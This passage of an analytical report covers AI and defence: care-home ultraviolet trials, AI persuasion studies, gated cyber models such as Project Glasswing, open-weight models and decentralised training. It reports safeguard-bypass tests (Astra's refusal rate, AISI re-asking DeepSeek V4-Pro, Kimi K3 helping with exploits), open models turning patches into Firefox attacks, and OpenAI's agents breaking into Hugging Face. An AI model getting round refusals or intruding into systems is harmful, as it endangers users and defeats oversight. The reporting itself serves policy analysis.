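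Infections would fall by less than the number of airborne microbes, because people also catch diseases at close range, from surfaces and in rooms without lamps. Suppose 40 per cent of a care home's infections come from shared air in its common rooms, and lamps there remove 95 per cent of the microbes. Even if infections from that air also fell by 95 per cent, the home's total would fall by only 38 per cent.

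Kristensen and colleagues tested the lamps in 12 Danish care homes with 635 residents over six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88 per cent fewer infections treated in hospital than the homes without lamps. The home with lamps in both had 31 per cent fewer, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been anything from a 77 per cent reduction to a doubling.

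The 88 per cent figure is hard to believe. More lamps should not have produced a smaller benefit, and the total included urinary infections, which often come from a patient's own bacteria. The researchers did not assign the homes at random, and the home with the best result cleaned its common rooms every day, unlike most of the others. UV Medico, which made the lamps, is one of the listed affiliations. Kristensen and colleagues call the results preliminary and say bias or chance is a likely explanation for the pattern.

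A randomised trial of an older technology, conventional ultraviolet light, found a smaller effect, with respiratory infections in care homes about 9 per cent lower when the lamps were used. Conventional ultraviolet light can injure people, so installers usually direct it at the upper part of a room. Far-ultraviolet lamps might do better because they treat the whole room.

*Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* describes a trial, now under way, that randomly assigns sections of care homes to far-ultraviolet lamps or identical-looking lamps that give only visible light. Neither residents nor researchers know which lamps are which, and the trial will compare respiratory illness in the two groups over three years. Unlike a chamber experiment, the trial could show whether the lamps prevent infections.

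As with solar panels, the buyer controls the lamps unless the maker can switch them off remotely. The Danish researchers found a few lamps unplugged. Residents have less control over lamps in shared rooms, so they have good reason to want independent checks of the exposure limits and of any ozone the lamps produce.

### A faster persuader

Tools for shared fact-checking and deliberation have to contend with AI persuasion, which is improving too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, prepared in advance, practised for hours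 and could win £1,000.

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted an AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This agrees with earlier experiments summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which found that the amount of factual detail mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual. The same ability could help an AI explain a vaccine or correct a rumour, so the experiments do not show that AI persuasion always favours deception.

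Community Notes works on public posts, but other people can't see a private conversation with a chatbot to annotate it. The conversation can also end long before a note could appear. Limiting the speed and length of political chatbots' replies might reduce their advantage, but companies would have to apply the limits, and people running their own models could ignore them. Another AI could check claims as they arrived, much as Buterin wants one to check payments.

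### Testing who has control

A trial gives good evidence of better defence if it measures the harm itself, in the places where people will use the tool. The randomised lamp trial should do both. The AI Cyber Challenge measured repairs in a contest, and the studies of Community Notes measured sharing, which is only loosely connected to what people believe or do. Opponents may adapt after a trial ends. Criminals can look for flaws that the repair systems tend to miss, and propagandists can move from public posts to private chats.

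The effects of control are harder to test because most trials don't vary who controls the tool. X runs Community Notes both for users who see a note and for those who don't, so comparing the two groups cannot show what would happen if X withdrew the scheme. Trials are also usually too short for an operator to raise its prices, change its rules or go out of business. The shutdown of the AI Cyber Challenge's cloud was an accidental test, which the published systems largely failed.

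Researchers could run such a test deliberately. They might give one group of hospitals a repair tool hosted by a supplier, and have another group run the same tool on their own machines, with staff trained to maintain it. After a year, they would cut off the supplier's service for a month, with emergency support ready, and compare how many new flaws each group repaired. A third group could have the right to switch to a competing supplier. If those hospitals recovered within days, that would be evidence that a practical right to leave can protect hospitals almost as well as running the tool themselves.

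## Deployed systems: AI in cyber defence

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected organisations AI models that were exceptionally good at finding software flaws, and kept these abilities from everyone else. They wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had similar models. This was an attempt to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer, and there are public counts of the resulting repairs.

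### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to use its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public because it feared that criminals and hostile states would use it for attacks, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous requests.

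The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

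An AI model can protect many more people than have access to it. When a browser maker repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. A May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's next-best model. This was not a controlled experiment, since the code and the effort may have differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model changed what Mozilla repaired.

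By then, Anthropic and its partners said they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders could check little of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was simply asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds details of unpatched flaws because they would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that people can later confirm that nobody has rewritten the description, but the fingerprint does not help anyone judge the flaw in the meantime.

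### Repairs in open-source software

The best figures are for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's models search the code for possible flaws, and outside security firms check some of them. The maintainers then receive a private report. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

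| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of flaws with a patch doubled, the number without one almost tripled. Even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. At the repair rate in the earlier buffer example, with maintainers fixing half of the remaining flaws every three months, only about 29 per cent would have been left.

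These figures may make the delay look worse than it is. Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement. It sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some of these may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the November totals leave out many duplicates, so some of the May reports may not have needed a separate fix. But a patch protects users only once they install it, and Anthropic does not count installations.

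Reviewing and patching flaws are the slow steps because they need people. By November the models had identified 37,966 possible flaws, but security firms had reviewed only 6,376, of which they confirmed 94 per cent as real. Some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

Companies patched their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic knew of by November. These flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies' control over their own code. Open-source software might therefore benefit more from additional programmers than from a better model.

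Most of Anthropic's support has been in credits. In August it promised another $35 million in credits to organisations that help to secure open-source projects, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). This brings the total to up to $135 million in credits, compared with $4 million in direct donations. Maintainers can use credits to draft and test patches, but not to pay someone to review them, and the credits tie the work to Anthropic's models.

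### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted some functions of GPT-6 Astra instead of withholding the whole model. *Path to Astra*, published shortly before the model's release in September 2026, explains that the most advanced cyber functions would go first to a group of testers and later to members of a defensive programme called Daybreak Blue. The testers included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

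The public version relies partly on the model's refusals. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried five times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

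1 − 0.915⁵ ≈ 36 per cent.

Repeated attempts are unlikely to be independent, and monitoring might stop a persistent attacker. Still, the calculation shows why a high refusal rate may not make a dangerous function safe to release. These safeguards can also interrupt legitimate security work.

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with restrictions and offered Mythos 5 to approved users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same underlying model. Approval therefore mainly means fewer restrictions.

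Both companies also let customers benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Since August, Anthropic's customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches, but they cannot ask it to write an attack. OpenAI works through approved security firms, which use the models themselves and pass the results on to customers, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This protects more organisations, but a hospital served this way depends on both the security firm and OpenAI.

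### Who came first and who chose

Glasswing's first participants were mostly large technology companies and other organisations behind widely used software. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

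This is a reasonable way to get the most protection from a limited number of approvals, but it leaves small organisations until last. A regional clinic may be vital to its patients and still never meet such a standard. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but about 200 organisations had access at the time.

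The access rules later loosened. Anthropic had invited open-source maintainers to apply from the beginning, and in October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* lists independent researchers and maintainers among those who can apply for the Defense Access level. The price has also fallen by about two-thirds, from $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2. But a small firm would still have to pay someone to check the findings and install the fixes.

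There is less evidence about poorer countries. The organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries, which Anthropic did not name. Its published findings include a flaw in DHIS2, open-source software that many low- and middle-income countries use to manage health data. Those countries can benefit from a repair without access to the model. They would need some kind of access to the model to look for flaws in software they wrote themselves and did not want to share.

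Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of the recipients, but the American government could overrule them. The June shutdown of Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, so approved defenders lost a tool they had just received. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, with the government's approval, for some American organisations. Even without government action, Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access, a right it reserves in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

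### The PHP flaws

In October 2026 two critical flaws in PHP, an open-source programming language, put many websites at risk. Around 70 per cent of sites whose server language is known use PHP, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The developers planned to publish the flaws and the patches together on 21 October, but somebody revealed the flaws' existence on a public forum the day before.

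Here too, some defenders got the patches before the public did. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that these were the suppliers of Linux systems and paid long-term support. A popular collection of PHP packages maintained by a volunteer had no update on the day of release. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked the known attacks for all its customers, including those who pay nothing. A small site that relied on Cloudflare may well have been safer that day than one whose owner ran everything independently.

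Other sites had no simple fix. At the time, 73 per cent of PHP installations used versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The developers published source-code fixes for some of these versions, but these were meant for people who could build the software themselves. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any systems they could not fix at once.

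After the emergency release, PHP's *News Archive* (2026) advised users to keep one feature switched off until the next regular release, because a related flaw could still affect a rare combination of settings. The project also had to rebuild its Windows packages to repair a separate flaw in a bundled component. A site owner who installed the first update and thought the emergency was over might have missed both notices.

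The maintainers had known about the underlying flaw for two years, but they had not considered it urgent and had struggled to find a fix that would not break other software. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain the language. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that frontier AI had made it much easier to turn the flaw into a working attack.

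A model that can demonstrate an attack could also have helped the maintainers by showing them earlier how serious the problem was. This is a reason to give small projects access to the same abilities that make a model dangerous. Tom's Hardware credits the discovery to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is older than Astra, so withholding only the newest abilities may not prevent such emergencies.

### Time for repair and the power to choose

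Gated access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, attackers do worst when only the defender has the better tool. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without restrictions in April, attackers could have used it to search for the 1,499 reported flaws that still had no known patch in late May. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Every patch that users install before those models arrive reduces what attackers can do with them.

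But the backlog doesn't point to an obvious date for ending the restrictions. Between May and November, maintainers patched about 23 of the reported flaws a week. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if nobody found more. If wide access had to wait until defenders caught up, a temporary restriction could become permanent. If attackers will have similar models within a year, a small firm that the companies have not approved for access gains little from waiting.

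Critics also object that the AI companies themselves choose who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with a restricted model can offer services that rivals without one may be unable to match. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial interest in which defenders become customers. This does not show that either company has chosen unfairly, but it is a good reason for someone else to review their choices. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do this kind of work, but in October it was still setting the terms of access itself.

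The first link in the three-link test is fairly clear, because Mozilla and other developers made repairs that they probably would not have made so soon otherwise. Defence has improved wherever users have installed those repairs. There is much less evidence that attacks have become rarer, and CyberScoop cites a joint report in which three security organisations predict that defenders will be overwhelmed in the near term.

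Control over the tools has become more concentrated. Security firms used to compete mainly through their staff, data and infrastructure, but according to Axios they now also need access to models that a few companies control. Reliance on these models matters much more for a hospital that needs a restricted model to find next month's flaws than for repairs already in place, because a patched browser stays patched if Anthropic withdraws its model. Funding independent maintainers and building scanning tools that work with several companies' models would reduce this dependence.

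### Replacing encryption in time

Public-key cryptography depends on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers to solve. A large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the older methods, so the American standards agency NIST has approved post-quantum replacements. No such computer exists yet, but the change is urgent because attackers can store encrypted data now and decrypt it later.

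MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the replacements. Anthropic used its Claude models in the research and said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. An independent panel of cryptographers also concluded that the attack falls far short of compromising the current standards, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

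Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of American national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. In a joint statement summarised in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), the NSA and two other American agencies also said that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the faster move in a statement included in Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*.

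A large quantum computer would break the older methods, so moving quickly to the new standards still makes sense, even though their mathematics has just come into question. Nobody has demonstrated a practical attack on the new methods, and the independent panel recommended using their highest security levels. Many browsers and cloud providers are also introducing connections that combine an old method with a new one, which should stay secure as long as either method remains unbroken.

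Longer keys help against attackers who only have more computing power, but a mathematical discovery can weaken every system that uses the same cryptographic method. AI may make such discoveries more frequent, so defenders also need to be able to change methods quickly.

Large companies can already provide post-quantum encryption for part of the internet. Cloudflare says that 73 per cent of the human traffic reaching its network uses it, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. Older equipment is harder to change. Many devices check their own software with a cryptographic method built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that some owners may have to replace the device. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that a June order gave American agencies until 2035 to complete the change. Clinics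 and water utilities with old equipment and little money may well take longer.

Decentralised systems such as Bitcoin and Ethereum have no central operator. This protects users from interference, but it can slow an urgent repair because nobody can order everyone to change methods. Both systems rely on one of the older cryptographic methods, and many of the identity proofs that Buterin recommends also use cryptography that a quantum computer could break. Developers of decentralised systems therefore have good reason to agree on a procedure for replacing the cryptography before they need it.

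The agencies did not say which cryptography the discoveries affect, or whether their warning covers anything beyond Anthropic's published papers. The independent panel could examine those papers, but if the agencies also know of unpublished results, other governments and small developers have to plan an expensive change without being able to judge the evidence.

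## Market measurements: open-weight models and shared training

Anthropic and OpenAI decide who may use their restricted models, and they can later change those decisions. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this power over the published version, because anyone can download a copy. Publication spreads access widely but has a much smaller effect on who produces models. Its effect on control depends on who owns the computers and websites that users still need.

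### What users get with the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can run it privately and retrain it for a particular job. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the developer cannot change or withdraw a copy already in use. A hospital running its own copy would therefore keep its model in a shutdown like Fable 5's.

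Many companies can also sell access to the same open model. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3, whereas only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Unlike the supplier in the earlier HHI example, which could cut off all ten resellers, DeepSeek cannot cut off these 16 hosts, because each can keep its own copy of the model.

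But users of open-weight models still need computers to run them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters. Even if compressed to half a byte each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which requires seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Most clinics would have to rent these machines. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) report in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that the mean size of models downloaded in 2025 was 20.8 billion parameters, but the median was 406 million. Most downloads were of small models, while a few well-equipped users ran huge ones.

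Developers also often release weights without the training data. Models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Without the data, outsiders cannot reproduce a model or fully check what went into it. People who have downloaded a model can keep using it, but they still depend on the developer for a better one.

### How far open models trail

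Epoch AI based its four-month estimate on an index that combines many capability tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. They averaged the time between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They used a generous standard, counting an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

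The average gap was 8 points on the index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so there is no sign here that open models are catching up. The true gap may be larger because of the bias in public tests mentioned earlier and because companies sometimes keep their best models private. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, also objects that such comparisons use simple software set-ups, while developers train their models to work with more elaborate coding tools.

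To measure hacking ability, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

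The network tests are weaker evidence, because there were few of them and nobody was defending the networks. AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the recent jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later results support this caution. The Decoder, a technology publication, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test but was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months.

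An attacker can partly make up for an older model by running it more often. A long attack attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would buy about 71 attempts with V4-Pro. But extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and V4-Pro did noticeably worse in the simulated network.

### Cheap models, concentrated revenue

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. Between May and September 2025, open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones on average. They scored about 90 per cent as high on a test of graduate-level science, yet they handled only 21 per cent of the tokens and earned 4 per cent of the revenue. After Nagle and Yue adjusted for price and test scores, open models still got roughly 63 to 88 per cent less use than closed ones.

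Many customers could apparently have paid less for a better model. Nagle and Yue estimate that moving them to open alternatives would cut average prices by about 70 per cent, saving $24.8 billion across the market in 2025. The figure is rough because OpenRouter handled less than 1 per cent of the market and test scores do not measure everything customers care about. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, suggests that customers stay with closed models because they have built software around them, trust familiar companies, want contractual assurances or are wary of Chinese models. Nagle advises the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software.

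These reasons matter for control as well as cost. A customer that would have to rewrite its software to switch models has less bargaining power than one would expect from the number of rival models.

Nagle and Yue's figures for the week of 14 September 2025 allow a calculation of the HHI. Among the ten largest model developers on OpenRouter, Anthropic had about 62 per cent of revenue, Google 19 per cent, and OpenAI and xAI about 8 per cent each:

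HHI ≈ 62² + 19² + 8² + 8² ≈ 4,300.

The remaining developers were too small to change this much. The result is more than twice the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports on a similar service that connects software to many models. Models from the four open-weight companies it counts processed 11 per cent of tokens in April 2026 and 36 per cent in July. DeepSeek's share alone rose from under 1 per cent to a quarter, while Google's fell from nearly 40 per cent to 11 per cent. Such a rapid change suggests that many customers can switch when a cheaper model is good enough.

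Revenue shifted more slowly. Open models' share of spending more than doubled in July, but only to 8.6 per cent. Anthropic received 65.1 per cent of spending with 30 per cent of the tokens. The increase in open models' share came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which do some of the difficult work that customers previously gave to closed models. DeepSeek's share of spending barely changed.

On OpenRouter itself, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly tokens in July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), the investor Tunguz put the open-weight share at 69.1 per cent of the tokens he could assign to a named model. But Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's figures are skewed towards models that customers cannot easily get elsewhere. Neither marketplace's figures include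 subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, or models that people run on their own machines.

| What the market measure counts | Period | Open-weight share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter revenue, ten largest developers (Nagle and Yue) | Week of 14 September 2025 | 3% | About 4,300 |
| Tokens on Vercel's service (Vercel) | July 2026 | 36% | About 1,800 to 2,000 |
| Spending on Vercel's service (Vercel) | July 2026 | 8.6% | At least 4,240 |

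Open models have therefore spread use much more widely than income, which pays for the next frontier model. Interconnects expects this division to last, with a few frontier companies forming an oligopoly like today's cloud providers and many firms sharing the revenue from open models. If so, most companies would have a choice of suppliers for routine work but few alternatives for the hardest tasks.

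Vercel's data also include a partial test of what happens when customers lose a model. Fable 5 returned to the service on 1 July after its three-week shutdown, and its use soon recovered to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. The original users may have found good replacements, but Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so they had had little time to become dependent on it.

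### Who makes the models people download

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open models. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work there, analysed 2.2 billion downloads made between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, only models less than a year old, because automated software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

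Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60 per cent of downloads of open-weight models. Then individuals and online groups began building their own versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, and concentration fell sharply. It began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models became popular. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from China accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads and those from the United States for 15.8 per cent. Models from unaffiliated users and international online groups made up much of the rest.

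The ten largest uploaders had 53 per cent of these downloads. Their published shares give an HHI of about 460, and all smaller uploaders together could add only about another 100. This low figure may overstate competition among developers, because some large uploaders distribute other developers' models. The largest, with 16.4 per cent of downloads, repackages models to run on ordinary computers, and three such groups accounted for more than a fifth of downloads. If DeepSeek stopped publishing new models, these groups could keep distributing the old ones but would have fewer new ones to repackage.

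People who adapt an open model take part in production, because they can make a medical or regional-language version the original developer never planned. But they still start from a base model someone else paid to train.

### Training over the internet

More groups could train base models if they could pool computers in different places. The main obstacle is communication between those computers. In ordinary training, every machine holds a copy of the model and uses different text to calculate how each parameter should change. The machines then average their results before taking the next step.

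For a model with 10 billion parameters, sending one 4-byte number per parameter takes 40 gigabytes of data. This takes 0.8 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but 320 seconds over an internet connection of 1 gigabit per second. If each training step needs 20 seconds of computing, machines connected over the internet spend 94 per cent of their time waiting.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that lets machines take many steps alone before they compare results. After each round, they calculate their average change:

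Δ = (1/k) × [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)]

Here θ is the set of shared parameters at the start of the round, θ₁ to θₖ are the versions the k machines have reached, and Δ is the average difference. The shared model then moves in the direction of the average change, with some momentum from earlier rounds. In the researchers' experiments, eight groups of machines produced a model about as good as usual while communicating 500 times less.

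If the machines in the example communicate every 100 steps and compress each number to one byte, they send 10 gigabytes after every 2,000 seconds of computing. Sending takes 80 seconds, so they spend less than 4 per cent of the time waiting. This cuts the data sent 400-fold, because the machines communicate 100 times less often and each number is a quarter of the size. If they wait too long between rounds, however, their copies of the model can drift apart, and averaging them may produce a worse model.

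The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines across three continents. It reported that the machines were computing 83 per cent of the time. A larger run, which its developers described in 2026, trained the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text.

A common estimate of the computing needed is six operations per parameter per token:

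6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵ and xAI's Grok 4 about 5 × 10²⁶, though the last two figures are speculative. Covenant-72B therefore used about a seventh as much computing as DeepSeek-V3 and about a thousandth as much as Grok 4.

Epoch AI separately estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. This seems optimistic, because early projects were tiny and each further increase requires organisers to recruit far more machines.

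Most people also can't join shared training with a home computer. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or roughly 1,150 gigabytes for a model the size of Covenant-72B, and in DiLoCo's basic form every participant must hold the whole model in memory. Prime Intellect itself trained the later INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 chips, starting from one of Z.ai's open models. So far, published weights have probably done more than internet-wide training to help small groups make useful models.

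### Openness as a business strategy

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* in 2024 that openness alone will not make AI less concentrated. They accept that it lets people inspect, reuse and extend models, but most groups still lack the computing power, data and staff to compete, and large companies can use openness to strengthen their position. For example, outsiders who use PyTorch and TensorFlow, free AI software toolkits created by Meta and Google respectively, make improvements and learn skills that fit those companies' own systems. Companies can also invoke openness to argue for lighter regulation.

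The rise of Chinese open-weight developers counts against part of this argument. DeepSeek's cheap models took customers from Google, and American companies lost their dominance of downloads. Publishing weights helped challengers enter a market that had looked closed.

But some of these challengers are already powerful. Tencent and Alibaba are among China's largest technology companies. Epoch AI's data list Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an online service. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, did not publish those of Muse Spark in April 2026. A company can use open models to attract developers and then keep the weights of better ones private.

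Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so companies must expect to gain later. If those expectations change, they may stop releasing open models. The computer scientist Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks that Chinese industrial policy is probably also a reason for open releases, though outsiders can hardly measure how much it matters. A state that supports open models to gain influence abroad could withdraw its support if that served the same aim.

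Open developers may also depend on the frontier companies they compete with. American companies accuse some of them of distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Artzi points out that, if the claims are true, the closed companies are paying for much of the open models' progress. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that distillation is becoming harder, because the most valuable training material is now the tasks and environments in which companies train AI agents, and these are easier to hide. Chinese laboratories also complain of a shortage of computing power. Neither problem affects already published weights, but both could limit who produces the next generation of models.

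### Nvidia and Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open. The purchase closely fits Widder, Whittaker and West's argument, because the dominant supplier of the AI chips that open models need would also own the main place to find those models.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its promise. Every organisation that runs its own model needs chips, so free models increase demand for what Nvidia sells. Nvidia could still favour its own chips while keeping every model free to download, for example by giving prominence to models that run best on them. A rival chipmaker might then struggle to attract users.

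Owning Hugging Face would also give Nvidia access to its internal records, which Longpre and colleagues relied on and which are more precise than the public download counts. Nvidia could see which models and developers were becoming popular before its competitors did, and it could decide whether independent researchers got similar data in future.

Nvidia could not delete copies that people had already downloaded, and developers can publish their weights on other sites. This limits its power much more than an ordinary customer's right to complain would. Regular independent copies of the most important models would preserve that limit, if the models' licences allowed redistribution. Public access to usage records and equal treatment of rival chips would need separate commitments, which regulators could make a condition of the sale.

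### Whether to restrict open models

The case for restriction is that publishing weights cannot be undone. A company that offers a closed model can monitor its use, ban an attacker or add safeguards, whereas people who run open weights can remove the safeguards. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive hacking without objection in the British and American tests.

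Developers of open-source software such as Firefox often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3, an open model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. An attacker with an open model could therefore attack users before the update arrives, without having to find a new flaw.

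American policy had previously favoured openness. In 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan encouraged their development. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models but apparently not open ones. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, did assess one open model, GLM-5.2. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when Z.ai released it, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

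Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, replies that defenders need open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Delangue argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

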